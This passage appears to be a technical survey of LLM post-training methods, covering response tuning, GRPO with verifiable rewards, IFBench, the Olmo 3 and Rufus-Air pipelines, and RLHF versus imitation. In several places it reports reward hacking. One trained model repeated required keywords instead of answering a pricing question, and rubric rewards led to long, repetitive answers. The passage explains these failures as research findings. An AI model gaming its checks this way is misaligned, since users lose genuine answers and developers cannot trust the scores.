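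The same thing happens when the answers are in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples, and Mistral-7B's score on first questions barely changed, from 6.99 to 6.94, so a base model doesn't need examples of how answers relate to questions. Keeping the questions and removing the answers lowered the score to 5.90, below the 6.52 it got with no examples. Misleading examples made the model's answers even worse, and its score fell to 5.04 when each question was given another question's answer.

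Response tuning shows that a model doesn't need paired examples to learn that an answer should address the request before it. If the tuning data didn't contain that connection, the model must have learned it in pretraining.

### Ranking answers the model would not write

If the connection is already there, a base model should prefer the right answer even when it wouldn't write it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by taking two random examples from Alpaca's training data, with instructions $x$ and $x'$ and answers $y$ and $y'$. The model passes if it gives the instruction's own answer a higher probability than the other one:

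$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The untuned Llama-2-7B correctly matched answers to requests for 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so for 77.4%. The figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. Random guessing would give 50%. Instruction tuning did not improve this matching ability, although it made the models far better at answering requests.

Some made-up numbers show how a model can pass this test and still fail to answer a request. Suppose that, after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives a particular tiramisu recipe a probability of $10^{-60}$, a poem about the sea $10^{-80}$ and the line "Give me a recipe for cake" $10^{-6}$. It ranks the recipe far above the poem but will almost always write something like the line about cake. Now suppose that response tuning makes every text in the style of an assistant's answer $10^{58}$ times as likely,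 relative to everything else. The recipe is now more likely than the line about cake and still far more likely than the poem. Tuning only has to make answers in general more likely, because the base model already ranks the right answer above the wrong one.

This explanation fits response tuning well, but the test is easy. The other answer is usually about a different subject, so a model could often pass just by giving higher probability to text that stays on topic. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers also favors short ones, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability. This may explain some of the failures. A harder test would compare a correct answer with a wrong answer of similar length on the same subject.

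### Poems, recipes, code and chess

Response tuning still teaches a model what good answers look like across many subjects. To test whether even that is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on one narrow task at a time, such as writing poems. Unlike in response tuning, they included the inputs, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title.

| Change to the base model | Training examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
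|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 0 | 24.4% | – |

All the win rates are against the same base model tuned on LIMA's full data. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained in prose that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on recipes gave a list of states, beginning with a hyphen like the ingredient lists in its training data. The model trained on mathematics used its training style mainly for questions that resembled its training problems. On other questions, the main trace of that style was that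 answers ended with four hash marks and a number, as the training solutions do.

The exception was the model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, so the model learns to start nearly every reply with one of them. The inputs may also have mattered, because they contained only the two players' ratings, while the other datasets included a request or question in ordinary language.

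The results show that training examples don't need to cover the kinds of request a model will later receive. Most of the datasets still paired inputs with fitting outputs, so the results don't separate the effect of a narrow task from the effect of pairing. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a company tuning a base model for one purpose may end up with a general chatbot and should test its safety accordingly.

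### Three hand-written rules

Many different kinds of tuning produce instruction following, so the change they make may be simple. Lin and colleagues' token comparison doesn't establish this. Hewitt and colleagues note that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

They therefore wrote the change by hand. At each step, their adapter multiplies the base model's probability for every token $w$ by a second probability, which comes from rules:

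$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score $s$, which multiplies its probability by $e^{s}$ relative to a token with a score of zero.

One rule steadily raises the end-of-sequence token's score as the answer gets longer. After 100 tokens the score reaches 6, which makes ending about 400 times as likely. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used in the answer, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth. The last rule changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. It lowers "I" by 5 and "should" by 6, because base models used such words to refuse requests for no good reason. It also lowers the angle bracket that begins the template's markers, and slightly raises line breaks, an exclamation mark and the symbols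 for lists and headings.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as with the best single-task training. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the token changes, so all three contributed.

None of the rules depends on the user's request, so any connection between the answer and the request must come from the base model and the template. The adapter shows that a simple change can make a base model answer requests. No one would find this change by accident, though. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules and their weights by hand, using 56 practice instructions, until the answers improved.

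### How much a 24% win rate is worth

The rise from 2.4% to 24.4% is large, but a 24.4% win rate is still far from parity. In chess, a player who wins 24% of the time is rated about 200 points below the opponent, while the response-tuned model's 43% corresponds to a gap of only about 50 points. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of the adapter's answers without selecting the best, and judged only one, an explanation of kickball, to be really good. The opponent was also weak by commercial standards, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,030 examples. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B with the URIAL prompt won only 7.3% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, the usual baseline for AlpacaEval.

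In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, a language model judged the results by comparing whole answers. Correcting for length removes one known bias, but the judge may still favor lists, headings or a cheerful tone, all of which the adapter's token changes encourage. Stopping in time and avoiding repetition also improve a text whether or not it follows an instruction, so some of the adapter's gain may come from better-looking text. This is less of a worry for response tuning, because An and colleagues' human raters also found most of the answers acceptable.

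Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model recognizes a request and gives a reasonable answer, and few test whether it meets exact constraints. Where researchers did test this, leaving instructions out of the training data made more difference. An and colleagues used InFoBench, which breaks each request into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on instructions with answers and 69% after training on answers alone. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the figures were 79% and 74%.

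One prompt was a request for five exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. The Llama model trained with instructions did exactly that. The model trained only on answers wrote sensible thermodynamics questions, but put the keywords before the questions and separated the keywords with commas.

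## Openly documented pipelines and what each stage contributes, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, developers have trained models directly to meet exact constraints by rewarding answers that pass a program's checks. A few groups have also published their data, their code and the model's scores after each stage, so outsiders can see what each stage improves. The leading companies have not published this information. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models like ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, and developers may train several specialized models and merge them, but the full details remain unpublished.

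### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with its training data, code and evaluation tools. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning with DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which the paper introduced. The last stage used only about 10,000 prompts.

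The institute then applied the recipe to OLMo 2, a model whose pretraining data is also public. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, about 74 times as many as InstructGPT had. The reinforcement learning data combined two sets of mathematics problems with prompts containing constraints like those in IFEval.

Outsiders can run this recipe, which was never possible with InstructGPT. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) put two copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through the whole official procedure to test whether a model retains traces of individual documents. Seeing a document once near the end of pretraining made its text slightly more probable, and 89% of that average effect survived post-training. This fits the idea that post-training leaves most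 of what a base model has learned in place.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 after RLVR. RLVR, the new method, therefore contributed little to instruction following at first, but later projects used it much more heavily.

### Rewards from a program

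InstructGPT's reward model predicted what a labeler would prefer, whereas a verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response directly. If the prompt asks for an answer in under 100 words, the program counts the words and returns 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with an answer key, and for a coding problem, it runs the code on test cases. A model can't earn this reward by sounding confident or flattering the user, but it can still exploit whatever the program fails to check.

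Most recent pipelines optimize these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO drops PPO's value function and instead compares answers to the same prompt with one another. In the version that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used, the advantage of answer $y_i$ in a group of $G$ answers to prompt $x$ is

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

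where $r$ is the reward. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words" and the model writes eight answers, with 84, 92, 97, 103, 118, 131, 150 and 210 words. The first three get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.375. Subtracting this average gives each short answer an advantage of 0.625 and each long one an advantage of −0.375. Training then makes the short answers more likely and the long ones less likely. The 103-word answer gets the same score as the 210-word one, and the 92-word answer gets full reward even if its explanation of photosynthesis is wrong.

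If all eight answers had passed, or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore try to remove prompts that are too easy or too hard.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the advantages become 1.29 and −0.77. If only one of the eight answers had succeeded, its advantage would be 2.65. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

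GRPO with a verifiable reward needs neither a value function nor a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and with it the frozen copy of the starting model, so only one of PPO's four models was left. Generating the answers now takes more compute than training on them. For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they used 20 machines to generate text and 8 to train on it. In one representative run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, and training took 125 of them.

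### When a prompt has several constraints

When a request contains several constraints, the reward has to combine them. Ettinger and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if an answer meets every constraint. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Replay Failures as Successes* that this makes rewards rare for a weak model. If a model meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, it meets all five only about 8% of the time, and about half of all groups of eight answers would contain no success.

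Pyatkin and colleagues instead add up the rewards for the individual constraints. This gives the model something to learn from more often, but the total doesn't show which constraint an answer failed. If a prompt asks for a short answer in French, an overlong answer in French can earn as much as a short one in English.

Zhang and colleagues tried to solve both problems by changing the instruction to fit the answer. If the prompt asks for a recipe in French, under 100 words and without commas, and the model writes a short French recipe with commas, their method removes the ban on commas from the prompt and treats the answer as a success. The original prompt and its failed answer also stay in the training data. The model can then compare two nearly identical instructions, only one of which the answer satisfies.

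### IFBench and new kinds of constraint

Developers often generate training data from IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on the test. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to find out whether such models had learned to follow constraints in general. It has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint. One requires twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another requires words at regular intervals to be in a given language, such as every third word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

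Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The low scores on the new test don't prove this alone, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for it. Their training experiment provides better evidence. They wrote 29 more kinds of constraint that appear in neither test, combined them with IFEval's 25, and attached one or more to requests from Tülu 3's data. They then used GRPO to train the version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 that had already completed DPO.

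| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO with verifiable rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The rise in IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 shows that training on some constraints carries over to others, though far from completely. It may carry over less well to constraints from an independent source, because the same team wrote the training and test constraints and designed the training set to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting.

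Other experiments suggest that some of what the model learns is specific to the values used in training. On tests with limits of 1 to 20 sentences, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 did worse than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on exactly those values, and often better. Training with more constraints per prompt also helped, even when the number exceeded that in the tests.

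Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, using the checking programs to choose the preferred answers for DPO. Further DPO on the DPO-trained Tülu 3 gave scores of 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, while GRPO on the same model gave 89.7 and 30.6. GRPO's advantage in this experiment was therefore mostly on kinds of constraint that the model had practiced.

The AlpacaEval column shows what the programs fail to check. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also demanded at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model solved nothing and simply repeated the highlighted keywords over and over. It had become better at meeting constraints and worse at the request itself. To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. An answer that met constraints gained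 an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. They describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, but on IFBench it was most of the gain. (This run was also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.)

### Rubrics for what a program can't check

Developers use a language model to judge requirements that a simple program can't check, such as whether a menu suits someone who mentioned a shellfish allergy three messages earlier. They write a rubric, which is a list of conditions for one prompt, and the model judges whether the answer meets each of them. Programs still check word counts and keywords.

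*VerIF* (2025) tested such a combination with and without each part. With both kinds of check, the trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72 on CFBench, a broader test of constraints. Without the judge model, these scores fell to 74.7 and 59. Removing the code checks lowered the IFEval score by up to 8 points but hardly affected CFBench. Surprisingly, the judge helped a lot on IFEval, where a program can check everything, and the ablation does not explain why. The IFEval score also fell to 76.9 when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced QwQ-32B, a smaller model that reasons before it answers, as the judge.

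A judge model brings back some of the risks of a learned reward, but a narrow question such as "Does the menu avoid shellfish?" is harder to exploit than a broad one such as "Which of these two menus is better?"

### Olmo 3 Instruct, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in late 2025, in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The institute published the data and intermediate models for every training stage, including pretraining. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

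Training for Instruct began with a version of Think that had completed only supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned it on a further 2.15 million prompts without reasoning traces. A test model scored 84.7 on IFEval when it started from Think and 81.0 when it started from the base model, and the final answers contained no leftover reasoning.

DPO came next, with about 260,000 pairs of answers. For many pairs, the researchers used no judge. They took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, assuming the larger model would usually do better. The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred one. Fine-tuning a Think model on the preferred answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. In conversational data, the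 researchers also limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one, to keep DPO from teaching the model to write long answers.

The last stage used GRPO on about 172,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, general chat and constraints (38,000 of the prompts). Programs checked the answers for mathematics, code and constraints, and a judge model scored the chat answers.

| Model | IFEval: SFT | DPO | RL | IFBench: SFT | DPO | RL |
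|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 37 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

After supervised fine-tuning, all five models met most of IFEval's constraints. DPO then raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by 8 points but slightly lowered the Think models' scores, whereas reinforcement learning added 1 point for Tülu 3 and more than 10 for the Think models. DPO made Instruct's answers more appealing. The 7-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.8% to 43.3% with DPO, then fell to 40.9% after reinforcement learning.

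The training data probably explains much of this variation. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used about 10,000 prompts, while Think's used about 105,000, of which 30,000 contained constraints. Supervised fine-tuning is just as sensitive to its data. In a test on OLMo 2, adding instruction-following examples to a base mixture raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1, while adding code, mathematics, science, safety, multilingual, chat or FLAN data lowered it each time. Which stage teaches a model to meet constraints therefore depends partly on which stage's data the developers put them in.

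Ettinger and colleagues also separated the effects of the two later stages by applying each stage alone, and both together, to the same 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Training | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.9 | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| SFT and RL | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 82.3 | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved IFEval scores by 5 or 6 points with or without DPO. DPO raised the average score but not the IFEval score. Each score comes from a single run, so the half-point difference between the last two IFEval scores isn't meaningful. When the researchers used only constraint prompts for reinforcement learning, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose, much as they had for Pyatkin and colleagues. Adding chat prompts scored by a judge prevented the AlpacaEval drop without lowering the IFEval score.

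### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

Rewards might be able to teach a model to meet constraints without demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO directly from the base model. One trained only on prompts with constraints, and the others trained on mathematics, code or a mixture. The reward rose during training for every model. For the constraint model, this means it met more of the constraints it was practicing, but not necessarily new ones.

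The base model performed much better when prompted with a plain description of the task than with a standard chat template, because its training data contained very little text with the template's markers. It did have some exposure to instructions and reasoning traces, which its developers had deliberately included late in pretraining.

As a control, the researchers also trained the base model with random rewards. For some other base models, random rewards had worked as well as real ones, possibly because the models had already seen the test questions in pretraining. Olmo 3 did not improve with random rewards, so its gains from real rewards probably reflect learning.

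Pyatkin and colleagues tested new constraints after training from a base model. Starting from the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The corresponding run from Tülu 3, a tuned version of the same base model, reached 92.2 and 44.6. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the higher IFBench score to a template that had the base model reason before answering, so the score isn't evidence that skipping supervised fine-tuning helps.

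The resulting models were also poor assistants. A Qwen2.5 7B base model trained the same way scored 87.8 on IFEval but won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. The verifiable rewards taught it to meet constraints, but little in the training encouraged it to give good answers.

### A pipeline for about $100

Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues value at $2.75 million. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much smaller pipeline, nanochat, in October 2025. Its code covers everything from splitting text into tokens to a web page for chatting with the finished model. Training its smallest standard version takes about four hours on eight rented processors and costs about $100. The model trains on web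 text, then on conversations and test questions, and then goes through supervised fine-tuning, with optional reinforcement learning on school mathematics using a simplified form of GRPO. The finished model converses at roughly the level of a young child and makes many mistakes. Nanochat shows that the whole pipeline fits into a small budget, but its standard tests cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't show which stage improves instruction following.

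### Rufus-Air

A team at Amazon published one of the most detailed recipes in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026). They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. They trained it in eight stages and paid no one to write or compare answers.

| Stage | Training data | Source of the reward | Result on a target test |
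|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.01 million examples | None | IFBench 57.8 |
| Reasoning | 121,161 problems | Answer keys and programs | GPQA 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | 29,405 problems | Test cases | LiveCodeBench 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction following | About 27,000 prompts | Programs and a judge model | IFBench 63.8 → 77.8 |
| General agent | About 2,000 tasks | Programs | Tau2-Retail 74.0 → 83.8 |
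| Coding agent | About 4,000 tasks | Test cases | SWE-bench Verified 65.6 → 67.8 |
| Search agent | About 2,200 questions | A judge model | BrowseComp 34.2 → 37.2 |
| RLHF | 75,815 prompts | A reward model | Arena-Hard 83.1 → 89.1 |

GPQA contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. The three agent benchmarks test how well models handle customer service, repair real software and search the web persistently. The Arena-Hard score is a win rate on difficult open-ended prompts, judged by a language model.

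Supervised fine-tuning used about 700 times as many examples as InstructGPT's and was the largest single expense the team could account for. Scores on the held-out tests leveled off during the first pass through the data, although the loss kept falling, so Chang and colleagues continued from a checkpoint taken after about 1.6 passes. Before any reinforcement learning, this model scored 88.3 on IFEval and 57.8 on IFBench. The official post-trained version of the same base model scored 83.0 and 33.6 after reinforcement learning.

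The team built two datasets for the instruction-following stage. The first contains 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints that a program can check. The second contains 13,000 conversations averaging about six turns. In these, a language model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, changing earlier ones and introducing distractions. Some conversations start with general rules from the developer, which the assistant must keep following even when the user challenges them.

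An answer earns a reward only if it meets every condition in the prompt's rubric. Chang and colleagues limited the rubrics to necessary conditions. When they had also included desirable ones, with about ten conditions per prompt, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers that covered as many as possible. With only the necessary conditions, its answers became shorter during training.

The stage lasted 90 steps, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts per step, or about 370,000 answers in all. IFBench rose from 63.8 to 77.8 and IFEval from 90.5 to 94.5. The largest gain, from 31.1 to 55.8, was on Multi-challenge, which tests whether the model can keep track of earlier instructions and details in long conversations. That gain suggests that supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to handle single requests much better than whole conversations.

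The IFBench gain is weaker evidence of generalization than Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, which kept the test's constraints out of the training data. Chang and colleagues screened their data for copied wording, which would not catch the same constraint phrased differently. Still, post-training can change this score a lot. In Chang and colleagues' own tests, the finished Rufus-Air scored 76.9 on IFBench, while two other post-trained versions of the same base model scored 33.6 and 29.3.

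The final stage trained the model to score well on a public reward model. The team calls this RLHF, though no person judged the model's answers. It raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, where the official version still did better at 60.3%. The IFBench score barely changed. A more varied set of prompts made the model worse at following instructions, apparently because the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to complicated prompts.

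### Why the stages come in that order

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages partly from basic to advanced skills and partly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Reasoning and coding come first because they are graded with answer keys and test cases, which are hard to exploit. RLHF uses a reward model, which is much easier to exploit, so it comes last, when no later stage can build on its mistakes and the model spends the least time exposed to it.

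The instruction-following stage is an exception, since it uses a judge model but comes before two agent stages with programmatic rewards. The team reasoned that the model already followed instructions fairly well, which left little room to fool the judge, and they saw no serious exploitation. They also found that this stage produced larger gains after reasoning training than directly after supervised fine-tuning. A model that has learned to reason can go through the constraints before it answers.

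That was one of the few choices the team tested directly. Another was whether to divide by the standard deviation in GRPO. In the search stage, a judge model sometimes gave slightly different scores to equally good answers, and this division can turn a small difference into a large advantage. In a group of 16, a single higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads the others by 1 point or by 0.1. The model did better without the division at every comparable point in training.

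Chang and colleagues mostly measured a stage's gain by comparing its model with the one from the stage before. An ablation would instead remove one stage, run the others and compare the finished models. The measured gains may therefore depend on everything that came earlier, and a later stage can undo them. For example, the coding agent stage raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. The Multi-challenge score rose from 55.8 to 65.8 in the stages after instruction following, but no one measured which of those stages was responsible. The team says its order of stages worked but doesn't claim that it is the best one.

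### Borrowed answers

Rufus-Air needed no new human labels because other models wrote and filtered much of its training data. Many of the 17 public datasets used for its supervised fine-tuning contain answers written by models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For the instruction-following stage, a large Qwen3 model expanded a handwritten list of constraints into thousands of combinations and wrote the programs that check them. GPT-OSS also filtered the reasoning and coding problems, keeping those that were solvable enough. Olmo 3 also depends on other models, taking its preferred answers from Qwen3 and many of its demonstrations from GPT-4.1.

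This makes the contribution of supervised fine-tuning hard to interpret. Rufus-Air scored 57.8 on IFBench before its own reinforcement learning, but the models it imitated had often been through reinforcement learning themselves. Some of what its developers credit to supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from another company's reinforcement learning.

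## What reinforcement learning adds to imitation, 2023 to 2026

InstructGPT outperformed its supervised baseline, but it was also trained on far more human judgments than the baseline, so the comparison couldn't show whether reinforcement learning is better than imitating good answers. From 2023, researchers proposed several reasons why it might be, and tested some of them in experiments that gave both methods the same data. Training a model on its own scored answers often helped, though the reason isn't settled, and this training can also make the model's answers more alike.

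### Exact wording and negative examples

Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstration. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg calls this the most intuitive argument for using feedback instead, but he is not convinced by it because supervised learning works well in practice.

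He thought negative feedback was a better argument for reinforcement learning. Demonstrations contain only good answers, and a careless demonstrator can leave out the examples that would rule out a wrong generalization. A model that is scored on its own answers learns when they are wrong, as long as the scores are accurate. Zephyr's results fit this argument, since DPO improved the model and further imitation of the top-scored answers made it worse. But they also show that a model can learn from negative examples without reinforcement learning.

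Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, tested the argument about wording by using ordinary demonstrations as a reward. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. An embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processes each answer $y$ and the demonstration $y^*$. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert \, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

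RLSR gives a high reward to an answer that means the same as the demonstration, even if it uses different words. With 100,000 examples from one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 26.3% after RLSR, and 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning followed by RLSR. RLSR outperformed fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, but it took more computation because the model had to write 800,000 answers in each pass through the data.

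RLSR did worse than supervised fine-tuning on HumanEval, a programming test, when both used another dataset. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same model's score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RLSR raised it to 62.8% with a large embedding model and left it unchanged with a small one. A likely reason is that a working program and a broken one can have very similar embeddings.

### Judging is easier than writing

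People can often tell which of two summaries is better without being able to write a good one. This justifies collecting comparisons, but not training a reward model on them and then running reinforcement learning, since DPO can train directly on the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in theory, adding a reward model and reinforcement learning shouldn't help. The reward model learns about human preferences only from the comparisons, so its scores can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. The answers that the policy writes during training add no information either, because no person judges them.

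They also prove that the two routes produce the same policy under idealized conditions. DPO's derivation showed that a policy's log-probabilities can serve as a reward, so every policy corresponds to a reward function. If the reward model can represent those reward functions and no others, and training always finds the optimum, then fitting the reward model and optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons.

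In practice, the longer route, which trains a reward model first, worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained one model with ordinary DPO. For the other, the supervised model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. This second method, online DPO, resembles reinforcement learning in that the model learns from scores for its own answers. Both models had the same starting point, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of online DPO also improved the model that had already been trained with ordinary DPO.

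The researchers then tested possible explanations for why new summaries helped. Nearly tripling the data by adding more prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the new summaries did not help simply by providing more training data. Online training also improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the improvement does not seem to depend on reward models making better use of comparisons from many different sources.

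A reward model that gave each summary a single score predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy whose log-probabilities served as the reward, although both started from the same network and learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues argue that scoring a summary takes a simpler function than writing one, and that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions. On this account, reinforcement learning only has to find a policy that scores well under a simple reward function, while DPO has to learn the more complicated task directly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the policy.

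If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, online training improved the DPO model's win rate by only about 1 point. It brought no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human-written summary. Computing that score requires having the human-written summary, and a writer who has it can copy it. But the reward model may instead have been too inaccurate to help in the ROUGE-L experiment, because it is hard to learn a score that depends on a text missing from the model's input. All the experiments also used the same summarization task.

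### Answering without knowing

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, argued that imitation can teach a model to invent facts. OpenAI had touched on this danger in ChatGPT's launch post. Schulman's example, as reported by the news site The Decoder, was a training question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model didn't learn in pretraining that the film is called *Solo*, training it to give that title teaches it to name a film without knowing the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates ChatGPT.

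Goldberg considered this the core argument for reinforcement learning. When a model guesses, it is usually wrong, so a reward for correct answers discourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and the developer doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned. Demonstrations still help, because a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Schulman suggested teaching the model to express uncertainty by imitation, and using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

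OpenAI's RLHF instead used a reward model that predicted which answer a person would prefer. Schulman acknowledged that this doesn't measure how much more correct one answer is than another, and that labelers may lack the information to check a statement. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's supervised models had invented facts less often than its PPO models. However, OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarizing a given text, which weakens the objection, because Schulman's argument is about questions the model has to answer from memory.

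Later experiments tested how unfamiliar facts affect a model's memory. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly during supervised fine-tuning, and that their tendency to give false answers rises linearly as they learn them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. It stayed high when they left the unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

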